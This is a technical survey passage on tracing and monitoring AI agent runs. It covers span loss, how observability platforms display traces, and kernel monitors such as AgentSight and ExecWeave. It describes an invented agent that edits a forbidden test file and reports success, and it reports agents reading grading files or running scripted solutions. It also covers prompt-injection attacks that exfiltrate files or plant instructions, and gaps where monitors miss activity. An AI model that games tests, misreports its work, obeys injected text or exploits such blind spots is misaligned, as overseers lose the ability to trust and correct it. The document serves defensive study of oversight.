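### Queues, limits and crashes

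With sampling off, spans can still disappear between the program and the backend. Sending each span separately would slow the program down, so OpenTelemetry's SDKs usually collect finished spans in a queue and send them in batches. OpenTelemetry's specification sets these defaults:

| Setting | Default | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished spans waiting in the queue | 2,048 | The SDK discards new spans |
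| Spans in one batch | 512 | The rest wait for the next batch |
| Delay between batches | 5 seconds | The SDK sends a batch sooner if 512 spans are waiting |
| Time allowed for sending a batch | 30 seconds | The SDK cancels the attempt |
| Attributes on one span | 128 | The SDK discards further attributes |
| Length of an attribute's value | No limit | |
| Events on one span, and links on one span | 128 each | The SDK discards further ones |

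A single agent rarely fills the queue, but if 50 agents share a process and each produces 20 spans a minute, the queue fills about two minutes after the backend becomes unreachable. The SDK then discards new spans while the agents keep working. When the connection returns, the backend receives the queued spans but not the discarded ones, so the trace has a gap.

A missing span is easier to notice if it had children, because their parent identifier then matches no span in the trace, and some viewers mark this. If it had no children, as with most tool calls, nothing in the trace shows that it existed, and the remaining spans look like a complete run in which the agent did less.

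Long conversations can exceed the attribute limit in some older instrumentation, which gives each message one attribute for its role and another for its text. At that rate, 64 messages use up all 128 attributes. An agent whose prompt grows by two messages with every step reaches the limit by its 32nd model call, or earlier because the span also needs attributes for things like the model's name. Under the specification, SDKs must discard any attribute that would exceed the limit, so the newest messages are the most likely to be lost. The exported span includes a count of the discarded attributes. Attribute values have no length limit by default, so when messages are shortened, like those in the previous section, a particular product or backend has usually done it.

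When the operating system kills a process, the spans that matter most, those still open, are lost because the SDK sends a span only after it ends. Any finished spans still in the queue are lost too. If the machine in the invented run runs out of memory after 20 seconds and the operating system kills the agent, the spans for the agent and the repair script are still open and never reach the backend. The spans for the two earlier model calls and the earlier shell call probably do, since the last of them ended at 13.5 seconds. The trace then has three spans with a missing parent and no entry for the repair script, which may already have rewritten the test file.

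The last model call in the trace has the finish reason `tool_call`, which means the model requested a tool, but no tool span follows. A reader can infer from this that something was running when the process died, but not what it was if the trace doesn't include text.

Developers can close this gap by recording the start of an operation as well as its end. OpenTelemetry lets them add a function that runs whenever a span starts, which could write an entry to disk before the tool runs. A hook that runs before each tool call can do the same. Records from other processes also survive the crash. A gateway would still have its record of the model call, and an MCP server would still send its own span for a tool call it had received.

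### Settings for debugging and for a record of every run

A developer who wants to find common faults can accept most of these losses. If 5% of runs fail in the same way, a 10% sample of 10,000 runs will contain about 50 examples. An organization that may have to account for any particular run needs different settings:

| Choice | For debugging | For an account of every run |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at the start | A random share is enough | None |
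| Sampling at the end | Keep errors, slow runs and a random share | None |
| The caller's `sampled` flag | Follow it | Record regardless of it |
| Queue | Default size | Larger, with spans going first to a Collector that stores them on disk |
| Attribute limit | Default | Higher, plus a regular check of the discarded count |
| Operations in progress | Finished spans are enough | A separate entry when each tool call starts |
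| Unreachable backend | The agent continues | The agent stops before its next tool call |

The choice in the last row is the hardest. Software developers generally design tracing so that a fault in it can't stop the application, which makes sense for a shop's website. But if an agent may move money or delete records, an organization that promises a record of every action can't let the agent continue when nothing is recording it. None of OpenTelemetry's defaults stops an agent when recording fails, so the developer has to add that behavior to the framework.

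Storing every run costs less than the amount of data might suggest. Assume that a run has 100 model calls and 100 tool calls, that a span without text takes 1 KB, and that each step adds 4 KB of text to the prompt. For 10,000 runs a month:

| What the team stores | Per run | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Every span, without text | 0.2 MB | 2 GB |
| Every span, with the full prompt on each model call | 20 MB | 200 GB |
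| The same, for a 10% sample of runs | 20 MB | 20 GB |
| Every span, with each message stored once | 0.6 MB | 6 GB |

The full prompts take up so much space because each one repeats most of the one before, so the prompts in one run total 4 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 20 MB. If a backend charged 50 cents per gigabyte received, the 200 GB would cost $100 a month. Those prompts are roughly five million input tokens per run. Even at 30 cents per million tokens, the model calls would cost $15,000 a month, so storing everything would add less than 1%.

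Storing each message once also takes less space than keeping full prompts for a tenth of the runs. But the team has to write code to separate new messages from repeated ones, and a reviewer has to reassemble the prompts. If the framework condenses the conversation partway through a run, the store must also keep the condensed version, or the reviewer will reconstruct a prompt that the model never received.

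## How observability platforms store and display a run

A span that reaches the backend can still change or disappear there. The backend has to accept it, convert it to the platform's own data model, store it in a searchable form and display it with the rest of the trace. LangSmith, Langfuse, MLflow, Arize's Phoenix and Weights & Biases' Weave specialize in AI applications. Datadog, Honeycomb and Sentry monitor software in general and have added views for agents.

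### Receiving spans

LangSmith's endpoint for OpenTelemetry data confirms receipt of a batch before processing its spans. According to LangChain, which makes LangSmith, the platform holds a span that arrives before its parent. If the parent never arrives, LangSmith discards the span and returns no error, because it has already confirmed the batch.

A crash can therefore erase finished work as well as unfinished work. In the earlier example, where the invented run crashed after 20 seconds, three finished spans reached the backend without their parent. In LangSmith those three would expire too, leaving no record of the run. A very long run could lose its beginning the same way, because the agent's span ends last. Self-hosted LangSmith waits 12 hours by default, so if an agent worked for 14 hours, the spans from its first two hours would probably expire before their parent arrived.

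LangSmith also limits a trace to 25,000 spans and rejects any beyond that. At two spans per step, an agent reaches the limit after about 12,500 steps, so the longest traces that Maierhöfer mentions would exceed it.

Langfuse accepts incomplete spans and fills in what is missing, according to its *OpenTelemetry (OTEL) for LLM Observability*. If a span has a start time but no end time, Langfuse uses the start for both, so the operation appears to have taken no time. If both are missing, it uses the time of arrival. A tool call with zero duration may therefore have done work that the instrumentation failed to time.

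### Data models

All five specialized platforms organize their records into a tree by parent, as OpenTelemetry does, but they name the records differently. LangChain calls each record a run, meaning a single step rather than a whole agent run. Langfuse's *Core Concepts* calls it an observation. MLflow keeps the word span and describes a trace as stored in two parts, one for its spans and one for information about the whole trace.

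| Platform | Unit | Examples of types | Grouping of a conversation | Where people attach scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith | Run | `llm`, `tool`, `retriever` | Thread: traces with the same `thread_id` | A run |
| Langfuse | Observation | `generation`, `tool`, `agent`, `guardrail` | Session | A trace or an observation |
| MLflow | Span | `CHAT_MODEL`, `TOOL`, `AGENT` | Session: a tag on each trace | A trace or a span |

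Phoenix stores OpenInference spans. Each span must have a kind, such as `LLM` or `TOOL`. According to *GenAI Observability · Reference*, the backend uses the kind to decide how to display the span and what to add up. In Weave, the unit is a call, which is one execution of an operation. An operation is a function the developer has chosen to track. Wong and Chen describe both products as combining traces with evaluation.

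A score is easier to use later if it is attached to the right step. If a reviewer attaches a failure mark to the example run's whole trace, a colleague who searches for failed shell calls won't find it. MLflow separates feedback, which is somebody's judgment of an output, from expectations, which record what the output should have been. Microsoft's *Tracing Data Model* calls both of them assessments.

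All five platforms accept OpenTelemetry data. Phoenix uses OpenTelemetry for its own tracing, while the others convert what they receive. MLflow, for example, passes each span through a series of translators, one for each vocabulary it supports, including those of OpenTelemetry, OpenInference, OpenLLMetry and Langfuse.

Translations between span types aren't always exact. MLflow's *Attribute Mapping Reference* maps Langfuse's `retriever` observations to a retrieval span type, but its table for OpenTelemetry's operation names has no row for `retrieval`, so a document search that follows the OpenTelemetry conventions may appear with no useful type. A 2025 version of LangChain's *Trace with OpenTelemetry* listed seven run types for LangSmith, none of them for guardrails, so a safety check would have had to appear as another type.

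Translation can also merge the name of the requested model with the name of the model that responded. In the invented run, the first model call requested `example-model`, but the response came from `example-model-0901`. Langfuse and MLflow each map both names to a single model field, so a reader may need to look for the original attributes to know which model produced an action.

In LangSmith workspaces that organize traces by agent, a header on the export request, not the span attribute `gen_ai.agent.name`, determines which agent the spans belong to. The header applies to every span in the request, so if two agents run in one process and share an exporter, LangSmith assigns both agents' spans to the agent named in the header.

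### Attributes that a platform doesn't recognize

The developer of the invented run could change the shell tool's wrapper to compare the repository before and after each command and store the changed paths in an attribute called `app.changed_files`. The attribute would give the user the missing fact, that the test file had changed, but no platform has a field for it.

Langfuse stores attributes it doesn't recognize in a general field called `metadata.attributes`. A reader who opens the second shell call can see the changed paths there but can't filter on them, for example to find every run that changed a test file. The developer could make the attribute searchable by renaming it `langfuse.observation.metadata.changed_files`, but this would tie the instrumentation to one vendor.

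Databricks' managed version of MLflow, which differs from the open-source one, also keeps the attribute. According to Microsoft, it stays on the span, where users can see it in a tab and query it in the table of raw spans. It doesn't appear among the trace's tags or in the unified view of traces. LangSmith turns attributes that describe a whole process, such as its version, into metadata that people can filter by. LangChain lists the span attributes that it maps to fields, but doesn't explain what happens to the others. On any of these platforms, a developer can find out what happens to an unmapped attribute by sending a test span with a made-up one and searching for it.

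Storage design also affects searches. Steffen, Valeriy and Max (2026) describe in *Simplifying Langfuse for Scale* how Langfuse moved its traces in December 2024 from Postgres, a general-purpose database, to ClickHouse, which is built for analyzing large tables. In the current version, every operation is one row in a single table, and a trace is the set of rows that share a trace identifier. In a comparison with its rival LangSmith, which LangChain makes, Langfuse reports that LangChain replaced ClickHouse with its own engine on its US cloud service in May 2026, and that both companies redesigned their storage as agent traces grew to thousands of spans.

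Storing one row per operation makes it quick to search for a step in any run, but each row must contain the fields people search by. If only the agent's span has the user's identifier, a search for shell calls made for that user returns nothing, even if the trace contains some. Langfuse's libraries can copy such attributes to every span, and developers who use plain OpenTelemetry can do the same with baggage.

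### Trees and timelines

The tree indents each span under its parent, so a reader can see at once which agent started which step and which steps belong to a sub-agent. This makes it a good first view of a run with several agents. The invented run has only five steps, all directly under the agent, so its tree is little more than a list.

A tree doesn't show what a step relied on, and it becomes unwieldy in a run with thousands of spans. Langfuse (2025) added a log view that joins all the steps into one scrollable, searchable document. Langfuse also lets people query tool calls, and Maierhöfer suggests filtering for steps where the model called a sensitive tool. This filter works well for a tool that does one thing, such as issuing refunds, but it returns nearly every step for a coding agent that does everything through the shell.

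People often see a list of traces before they open one. In Databricks' MLflow, the previews in that list come from the messages on the root span, which would usually be the user's request and the agent's closing message. Someone scanning the list is therefore mostly reading the agents' own summaries. The preview of the invented run would end with "Fixed the date parser; all tests pass."

The same product takes the token total in its summary from the root span. If the instrumentation recorded tokens only on the three model calls, the summary would have no total, even though the calls used 11,300 input tokens. Langfuse instead stores token counts only on model calls and adds them up, which avoids counting the agent's total twice.

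A timeline draws each span as a bar whose position and length show when it ran. The invented run looks like this, with one block per second:

```
                         0         10        20        30
invoke_agent test-fixer  ███████████████████████████████████████
  chat example-model     ████
  execute_tool shell         █████
  chat example-model              █████
  execute_tool shell                   █████████████████████
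  chat example-model                                        ████
```

The second shell call accounts for 21.4 of the 39.2 seconds, so a developer looking for the cause of a slow run would open it first. In this run, the longest bar also happens to be the step that broke the user's rule, but a bar's length doesn't show how much the step matters. If a one-hour run fills a timeline 1,200 pixels wide, each pixel covers three seconds, and a command that deletes a directory in 50 milliseconds would fill a sixtieth of a pixel. A viewer may draw such a span with a minimum width, but a reader would still have little reason to click on it.

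Timelines also depend on the clocks of the machines that wrote the spans. If an MCP server's clock is half a second behind, its work can appear to start before the agent requested it.

### Conversation replay

A replay shows a run as an exchange of messages. Sentry's *Agent Tracing* describes a view that reconstructs a session as the user experienced it, with tool calls shown where they occurred. Clicking on a message opens the spans behind it. Sentry joins the traces of a session by their conversation identifier. LangSmith has a similar view called a trajectory, which is a flat list of the messages from the user, the model and the tools. Each message appears once, where it first occurred.

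Replay is the quickest way to find out what the user asked for, and the only one of the four views that shows the user's rule next to the agent's commands. It needs message text, so whether it works depends on the content settings described earlier.

With text on, a replay of the invented run starts with the instruction not to change the test file. It then shows the first test run with its one failure, the command `./scripts/repair_dates.sh`, the output "12 passed, 0 failed" and the closing message. The replay doesn't mention any edit to the test file, and the agent appears to have done a small job well. A reader who knows the repository might question the script, but others would have little reason to.

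A flat list of messages also leaves out nesting and overlap. If two sub-agents worked at the same time, their messages appear one after another, and a reader may mistake the second agent's message for a response to the first. The list doesn't show what the model received at each step, either. If the framework condensed the conversation after 60 steps and omitted the user's rule, the rule would still appear at the top of the trajectory, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it. To see that the rule was missing from the prompt, the reader needs the recorded input of the later model call.

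### Agent graphs

A graph draws steps as nodes and connects them with edges. In Langfuse, Kabardin (2026), in *Graph View*, describes two modes. The expanded mode gives every call its own node. The aggregated mode, which is the default, merges steps that have the same name and adds a counter, and it draws repetition as a loop. In the aggregated mode, the invented run would look roughly like this:

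```
test-fixer ──> chat example-model (3/3) <──> execute_tool shell (2/2)
```

A reader can see from the graph in a second or two that the agent is a model taking turns with one tool. This overview is helpful for an agent with eight tools and three sub-agents, or for noticing that a step ran 40 times instead of twice. But the graph of the invented run would look the same for any run in which this agent used the shell twice. The harmless command that ran the tests and the one that started the repair script share a node because both spans are named `execute_tool shell`. A reader has to select the node or switch to the expanded mode to tell them apart.

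The edges of the graph are less certain than the nodes, because in most cases nobody recorded them. Langfuse's *Agent Graphs* explains that the graph comes either from the timing and nesting of the observations or from an integration with LangGraph, a framework in which developers define an agent's steps as a graph. Langfuse infers a graph for any trace that has at least one observation of a more specific type than `span`, `event` or `generation`.

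The timing of an agent's steps shows their order but not whether one step used another's output. Suppose an agent searches the web from second 5 to second 8, reads a local file from 9 to 10, and starts writing a report at 11. A graph inferred from these times would lead from the search to the file to the report. If the report used only the file, the order would be correct, but someone investigating a false statement in the report could waste time checking the search results. When steps overlap, even the order is unclear. If two sub-agents finish at nearly the same moment, their times don't show which one's answer led to the next step. Kabardin's new renderer draws a given trace the same way each time, which makes graphs easier to compare but doesn't make inferred edges more reliable.

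Instrumentation can record these connections. In Datadog, a developer can add a span link from a model call to the tool call whose output it used, and the Execution Graph view can then draw that connection. The edge is accurate only if the code links the right spans, but it is at least intended to show dependence. Datadog stores links to other traces but doesn't draw them, so if an agent's run led to a background job with its own trace, the graph doesn't show that job.

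When the graph viewer in Wong and Chen's ExecWeave hides intermediate steps, it joins the remaining ones with a shortcut. It labels the shortcut as display-only, inferred and not causal, and keeps a reference to the hidden steps. Readers can then tell which connections came from the records. Wong and Chen haven't measured whether the graph helps people debug.

Other graphs combine many runs. Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, draws one graph for a set of traces and gives a dashed border to steps that appear in only some of them. The border could reveal that an agent occasionally calls a payment tool. It would not distinguish the invented run if the agent uses the shell in every run.

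### Agent spans beside ordinary service spans

Sentry displays agent spans in the same tree as the surrounding application's web requests, database queries and queue operations. Its rationale is that a bad answer may come from a slow query or a failed request rather than from the model. A developer who saw only the agent's spans might reword the prompt when the fault was a database timeout.

A database span can also record an effect of an agent's actions, which is more useful for establishing what the agent did. In the support-ticket example, separate code on the server writes the span `UPDATE tickets`. This span is evidence that the server sent the change to the database, though it may not include the ticket's number or the number of rows that changed.

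Honeycomb tries to cover work spread over several traces. Its Agent Timeline shows model calls, tool calls, handoffs between agents and their effects on other systems in one view, according to *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb*, IDM's trade-press report of the launch. The timeline is meant to let engineers work out how an agent contributed to an incident without piecing logs together by hand.

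General monitoring products also have dashboards for error rates, but a tool's error rate can differ from the share of agent runs it spoils. Sentry gives the example of a tool that fails 5% of the time and so spoils one agent run in 20. That holds if each run calls the tool once and can't recover from a failure. If a run makes ten independent calls, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, though an agent that notices an error may try again.

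Platforms for AI applications can also show service spans if they receive them. By default, Langfuse's own libraries export only spans related to language models, so they would not export `UPDATE tickets` unless the developer loosened the filter. Teams can also filter spans in the OpenTelemetry Collector. Langfuse's sample configuration forwards only spans whose `gen_ai.system` is `openai`. A team that copied it would lose the database spans, any tool spans without that attribute, and every model call recorded under the newer name `gen_ai.provider.name`. Langfuse warns that filtering single spans can leave traces incomplete and that it needs the root span to create a trace correctly.

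In the invented run, a general monitoring product would add nothing to the six agent spans, because the repair script used no web service or database. Wong and Chen found no documentation that LangSmith, Langfuse, Phoenix or Weave records processes and file changes on its own, so the edit would appear in those tools only if somebody wrote a span for it.

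## What tools do that the trace does not show

Even with content capture on, the shell span in the invented run holds only a command and its printed output. The processes the command starts, the files it changes and the connections it opens appear in a trace only if the tool's output includes them.

*Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026) examined 51 cases in which a vulnerability in open-source software took effect in an agent system. In 32 (62.7%), the effect was still identifiable in what the model received. In 15, some sign of it entered the tool's result but was lost in the framework's processing, for example when the framework converted an image to another format. In the other four, the tool's result contained no sign of it. A trace with raw tool results might preserve evidence of the 15, but no content setting could recover the four. The shares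 may differ for ordinary commands, since all 51 effects came from vulnerabilities.

Some coding agents keep a separate list of the files they change, but it mostly covers changes made with their own editing tools. According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, the Claude Agent SDK can back up files before its Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools change them, but it doesn't capture changes made by shell commands such as `sed -i`. Autohand, which makes another coding agent, says shell commands don't trigger its `file_modified` event and tells developers to check the files in the repository as well as the events. Neither list would include the test file in the invented run. Running `git status` afterwards would probably show the change, but not which process made it or when.

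A reader can't work out from a tool's name the effects that the trace leaves out. A traditional system call, a program's request to the operating system, has documented side effects. Steinder and Franke (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that agents' tools don't declare their side effects.

### The invented run in the operating-system record

An operating-system record is an independent log of the processes, file changes and network connections on a machine. Ordinary programs have to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or contact another machine. A recorder at that point can log these requests from any program without instrumenting it.

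Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, place an agent's own log beside the Linux audit entries for the same command. A simplified version for the invented run could look like this, with the agent framework running as process 4080:

```
Trace
13.6–35.0 s  execute_tool shell
             arguments  ./scripts/repair_dates.sh
             result     12 passed, 0 failed

Operating-system record
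13.62 s  process 4102 (sh)       started by 4080, runs ./scripts/repair_dates.sh
13.71 s  process 4103 (python3)  started by 4102, runs rewrite_dates.py
14.88 s  process 4103            opens src/dates.py for writing
15.02 s  process 4103            opens tests/test_dates.py for writing
15.10 s  process 4103            exits, code 0
15.14 s  process 4104 (pytest)   started by 4102, runs the tests
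34.91 s  process 4104            exits, code 0
34.95 s  process 4102            exits, code 0
```

The fourth line of the operating-system record contains the fact the user needed. The process numbers also link the test file to the agent, because process 4103 opened the file, process 4102 started 4103, and the framework started 4102. A colleague's text editor would have a different chain of parent processes, so the user could rule it out.

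The record shows that a process opened the file for writing, but not what it wrote, so the user would have to compare the file with an earlier version. The user's rule exists only in the prompt, and without it the line about the test file looks as ordinary as the one about the source file. In a real record, both lines would be hard to find among the entries for the many files that Python and the test runner open when they start.

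A tool's rules also have to cover the right behavior. AgentSpy, built by Bühler and colleagues, runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and applies fixed rules to its system calls, such as a ban on reading private keys. Its general rules allow writes inside the agent's workspace, because coding agents are supposed to change files there, so they would raise no alert about the test file. In a test with malicious instructions hidden in files that the agent relied on, the agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs, and the rules caught 14 of those 18. In all four misses, a script added an attacker's address to the repository's Git settings, which was also a change inside the workspace. The rules raised no false alarms in the 32 runs without an attack. To catch the invented run, a developer would have to write the user's instruction as a separate rule, such as "no process may open a file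 under `tests/` for writing".

### What the records showed about runs that passed their tests

Bühler and colleagues also used system records to study ordinary work. They ran Codex on 77 benchmark tasks with three models, three times each. In one run, the agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. The agent's own log contained a single piece of code that looked up seven titles, while the system record listed 35 connections to Crossref, a database of publications.

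In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the researchers read the reports for these and flagged 16 (18.2%) for activity unrelated to the task, such as contacting services it didn't call for. In six, all with DeepSeek's V4 Flash model, the agent had read the files used to grade it. In two, it had run the benchmark's scripted solution instead of working out the answer.

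These figures show what a passing test can hide, but a trace may still reveal some of it. For example, an agent that opens a grading file with a plain `cat` command leaves that command in its log. The researchers didn't report how many of the 16 cases a careful reader of the agent's log would also have found.

### Joining model traffic to system events

The system record shows what happened, and the model's messages contain the request behind it. AgentSight, by Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), collects both from outside the agent. It uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. The kernel checks each program first and rejects any that could make it crash or hang.

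AgentSight collects two streams of events:

1. Agents encrypt their traffic to a model provider, usually with a shared library such as OpenSSL. AgentSight attaches probes to the library's functions for sending and receiving. It copies each request before encryption and each response after decryption.
2. Other probes watch the kernel for new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and the processes that descend from it.

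A separate program then joins the streams using three signals. *Process lineage* connects a child process to the agent through its chain of parents. *Temporal proximity* connects a model's response to events that follow within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. *Argument matching* connects a response to later system calls whose arguments contain a file name, address or command from that response.

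In the invented run, the second model call ended at 13.5 seconds, and its response contained the command `./scripts/repair_dates.sh`. The matching process started at 13.62 seconds, so all three signals link it to the response. The write to the test file came 1.5 seconds after the response, outside the window, and the response contained no mention of the file. Process lineage alone is enough to link the write to the response.

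Finally, AgentSight gives the joined events to a second language model, which looks for signs of trouble. Zheng and colleagues describe three cases:

- A coding agent was told to build a project whose README sent it to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent read `/etc/passwd`, a Linux file that lists user accounts, and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model judged with high confidence that this was an attack.
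- A research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments. AgentSight noticed the unusual use of resources, and the second model identified the loop.
- Six coding agents worked on one repository. From 3,153 joined events, the team could tell that some agents were waiting for others to release locked files. In an ordinary trace, such a wait would look like a slow tool call.

The cases show that the method can work, but the team chose them and reports no rates of missed attacks or false alarms. The second model can also make mistakes. Bühler and colleagues avoid using a model as judge partly because an attacker can mislead the model by planting text in a tool's output.

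AgentSight needs no changes to the agent, so it also works with closed-source programs, as its developers say in eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 0.2.25*. But its probes require administrator rights, according to eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 0.2.14*. They also copy the conversation from the encryption library, so turning off content capture in the agent's own telemetry doesn't keep prompts out of AgentSight's records.

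### Effects that outlast the run

Process lineage fails when an agent's work continues through a program that the agent didn't start. For example, an agent might add an entry to cron, the Linux service that runs commands on a schedule, and then exit. When cron runs the command an hour later, the new process descends from cron, so AgentSight's filter excludes it. The hour's delay also puts it far outside the time window.

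*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracks an agent's effects across processes and files by labeling them. When its probes capture a prompt, the kernel program gives the prompt an identifier and attaches it to the agent's process as a label. Child processes inherit the label. When a labeled process writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any process that later opens or runs the file. In one test, a conversation produced a script that cron later ran, giving an attacker control of the machine, and AgentLoupe traced the attack back to that conversation. In a second test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions, and a later session obeyed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

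Bao and colleagues conclude from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks, but they list a direct comparison on such cases as future work. They also haven't measured how often their own labels are wrong. Labels can spread too far. For example, if an agent edits a configuration file that many programs read, all of those programs could end up with the agent's label. AgentLoupe limits this with rules such as starting a new label for each independent prompt.

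*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same workload under Langfuse and under its own kernel monitor. An agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A separate monitoring script, which the agent hadn't started, then read the renamed file and wrote to a log. Langfuse recorded the prompts and model calls but nothing that happened to the file afterwards. The kernel monitor recorded no prompts, but it captured the whole chain from process to file to process in all 30 runs of each of its two versions on each of two machines. The researchers scripted the chain in advance, so the result shows that the monitor records reliably but doesn't show that it would find an unknown problem.

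Langfuse can join the work of separate programs if those programs pass on a shared trace context, but an ordinary file doesn't carry that context to the next program that reads it.

Kernel monitors also miss some activity. Agent-Warden doesn't cover io_uring, a newer Linux interface for file operations, or memory-mapped files, which a program can change without making a write request each time. Its file labels disappear when the machine restarts, so a cron job that ran after a reboot would lose its link to the agent.

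### One candidate or no link

Two logs from the same agent are easy to match if both contain the identifier of each tool call. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes how investigators can match logs this way for the agent OpenClaw, whose session transcripts and log files both record the identifier. The kernel has only a process number, so a recorder has to infer which tool call each process belongs to.

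ExecWeave, by Wong and Chen, treats this inference as a claim that needs its own label. It separates four sources of evidence: reports from the agent or its framework, gateway records, records from the software running the model, and operating system observations. The combined graph preserves the source of every connection, and the original files stay unchanged.

An optional step links a command in a tool call to a process. For a command *s*, ExecWeave collects the set *K(s)* of observed processes that could match it, and applies this rule:

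φ(*s*) = *r* if *K(s)* = {*r*}; otherwise φ(*s*) = ⊥

Here φ(*s*) is the process linked to the command, and ⊥ means no link. ExecWeave links a process to the command only if there is exactly one candidate. The search starts when the agent issues the command and ends after three seconds by default, or earlier if the tool call finishes or the agent issues another command. A process can match by its program name or its arguments. Each link gets a score between 0.80 and 0.95 depending on the kind of match, but ExecWeave never uses the score to choose between candidates. It also marks every such link as inferred and not causal.

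The rule protects only against ambiguity that the collector observes. Suppose a model requests two `pytest` commands at the same time, for different test files. If the collector observes both processes, each command has two candidates, so ExecWeave links neither. If the first process crashes at start-up and the collector misses it, ExecWeave links both commands to the second process, which is wrong for the first command. If the second process then deletes a file, a reader could blame the wrong tool call.

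Wong and Chen reproduced this failure by removing the true process from artificial event records and leaving one similar process in place. The rule could then link the command to the wrong process. When records contained several candidates, the rule abstained as intended, while a version that always picked the nearest candidate made false links. A much simpler rule that compared only the programs' paths did as well as the full matcher on these records. The experiment supports abstaining when there are several candidates, but it does not support using the more elaborate matching.

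Evidence grades tell readers how well the records support a connection:

| Grade | Basis for the connection | Example from the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| A | A recorded system call, explicitly marked as causal | Process 4103 opened the test file |
| B | A process seen in periodic snapshots, explicitly marked as causal | Process 4102 started process 4103 |
| C | Something that happened during the session, with no known cause | The test file changed |
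| D | An inference | The second shell call corresponds to process 4102 |
| U | Missing or unclassified support | |

A finding that relies on several connections gets the weakest of their grades. The claim "the agent's second shell call changed the test file" would get a D, even if the file access had an A, because it depends on the inferred link between the call and the process. The grade does not measure how serious the action was. It also does not verify an event's source, so a false event labeled as coming from a system call could get an A.

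ExecWeave's collector determines which of the examples it would record. The portable collector, for Windows, macOS and Linux, takes snapshots of processes and connections, and separately receives file-change notices that don't identify the process responsible. In the invented run, it could show the agent, the script and the changed test file, but it couldn't connect the script to the file. A stronger collector for Linux follows system calls and can make that connection.

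### Processes that fall between two snapshots

A collector that takes snapshots can miss a process that starts and ends between them. If it takes a snapshot every *d* milliseconds and a process lives for *L* milliseconds, with *L* less than *d*, the chance that a snapshot catches the process is about *L*/*d*. Wong and Chen measured the actual rate by starting short-lived processes at random moments, 30 times for each setting. In the table, the last column is the estimate from *L*/*d*:

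| Median lifetime of the process | Time between snapshots | Detected | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 (60%) | 82% |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 | 3% |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 17 of 30 (57%) | 72% |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 (70%) | 61% |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 (43%) | 53% |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 | 100% |

The measured rates roughly follow the estimate, but they vary a lot by chance. For example, 18 of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42% to 75%. Delays on a busy machine also lengthen the real time between snapshots.

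ExecWeave takes snapshots of running processes at intervals as short as 20 milliseconds, but even at that setting it missed two in five of the shortest-lived processes. Many commands that agents run, such as a one-line edit to a small file, are about this short. If the snapshots missed the process that made such an edit, the file notice would still show that something changed, but the change could not be correctly linked to a tool call.

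### What it costs to observe a run

The measured added time ranges from almost nothing to about four times the original running time:

| Tool | Work measured | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, measured by its developers | Claude Code explaining a repository, writing code, compiling | 3.4%, 4.9%, 0.4% |
| AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | The same kinds of task | 4.5%, 2.5%, 1.7% |
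| AgentLoupe | The same kinds of task | 4.5%, 8.0%, 7.7% |
| Agent-Warden | 1,000 cycles of starting processes and handling files | 0.2% to 3.5% |
| ExecWeave's portable collector | Fixed amounts of file and process work: small, medium, large | 408.8%, 85.2%, 62.3% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. An agent spends much of a run waiting for the model, and observing the machine adds little overhead during that time. ExecWeave's workloads had no model and consisted entirely of work that a collector has to follow. ExecWeave lengthened the smallest from 0.09 to 0.47 seconds and the largest from 4.1 to 6.7. An extra 2.6 seconds would lengthen the 39-second invented run by about 7%. But Agent-Warden's workload had no model either, and its overhead stayed below 4%, which suggests that observing from the kernel adds less overhead than taking repeated snapshots. Wong and Chen themselves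 say that their results don't justify calling ExecWeave low-overhead.

The small overhead percentages are also uncertain, because an agent's running time varies far more than that from run to run. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without, and Bao and colleagues averaged five runs. When Bühler and colleagues timed AgentSpy over ten runs with and ten without it, the standard deviation ranged from 7% to 85% of the median. In 8 of 12 comparisons the agent was faster under observation, which must be chance. They found no significant difference, but calculated that detecting effects as small as the ones they saw would take between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition. It seems safe to conclude that kernel-level observation doesn't noticeably delay a typical coding agent, but differences of a percentage point or two are too uncertain to rank the tools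 by.

### One real run, and what the platforms document

Wong and Chen tested ExecWeave on one real agent system, a group chat built with the AutoGen framework and a small model running on the same machine. The model answered all four requests. ExecWeave observed the framework's process and its connection to the model, and produced a graph with 60 nodes and 61 edges. It linked three agents to the same process, because they ran inside a single framework process. If that process had changed a file, the operating system's record could not have shown which agent was responsible, and a reader would still have needed the framework's trace to find out.

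A single run can show that the parts work together, but not how well they work with other frameworks or with hosted models. All the measurements are from Linux, although ExecWeave also supports Windows and macOS. Wong and Chen didn't test whether people find faults faster or more accurately with ExecWeave's graphs, so its practical value to an investigator is unknown.

They also compared the documentation of ten systems as of September 2026. Besides the platforms described earlier, their table includes AgentOps, which records agent sessions, and the research systems AgentGraph, AgentSeer and Graph of Trace, which build graphs of agent runs.

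| System | Observes the operating system independently | Source of process, file and network evidence | How it connects that evidence to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith, Langfuse, Phoenix, AgentOps, Weave | Not documented | Spans that the developer adds | The developer's instrumentation |
| AgentGraph, AgentSeer | Not documented | Whatever the input trace contains | Derived from the trace |
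| Graph of Trace | Not documented | Tool and code events | Derived from those events |
| AgentSight | Yes, in the Linux kernel | Its own probes | Matches the two streams as they arrive |
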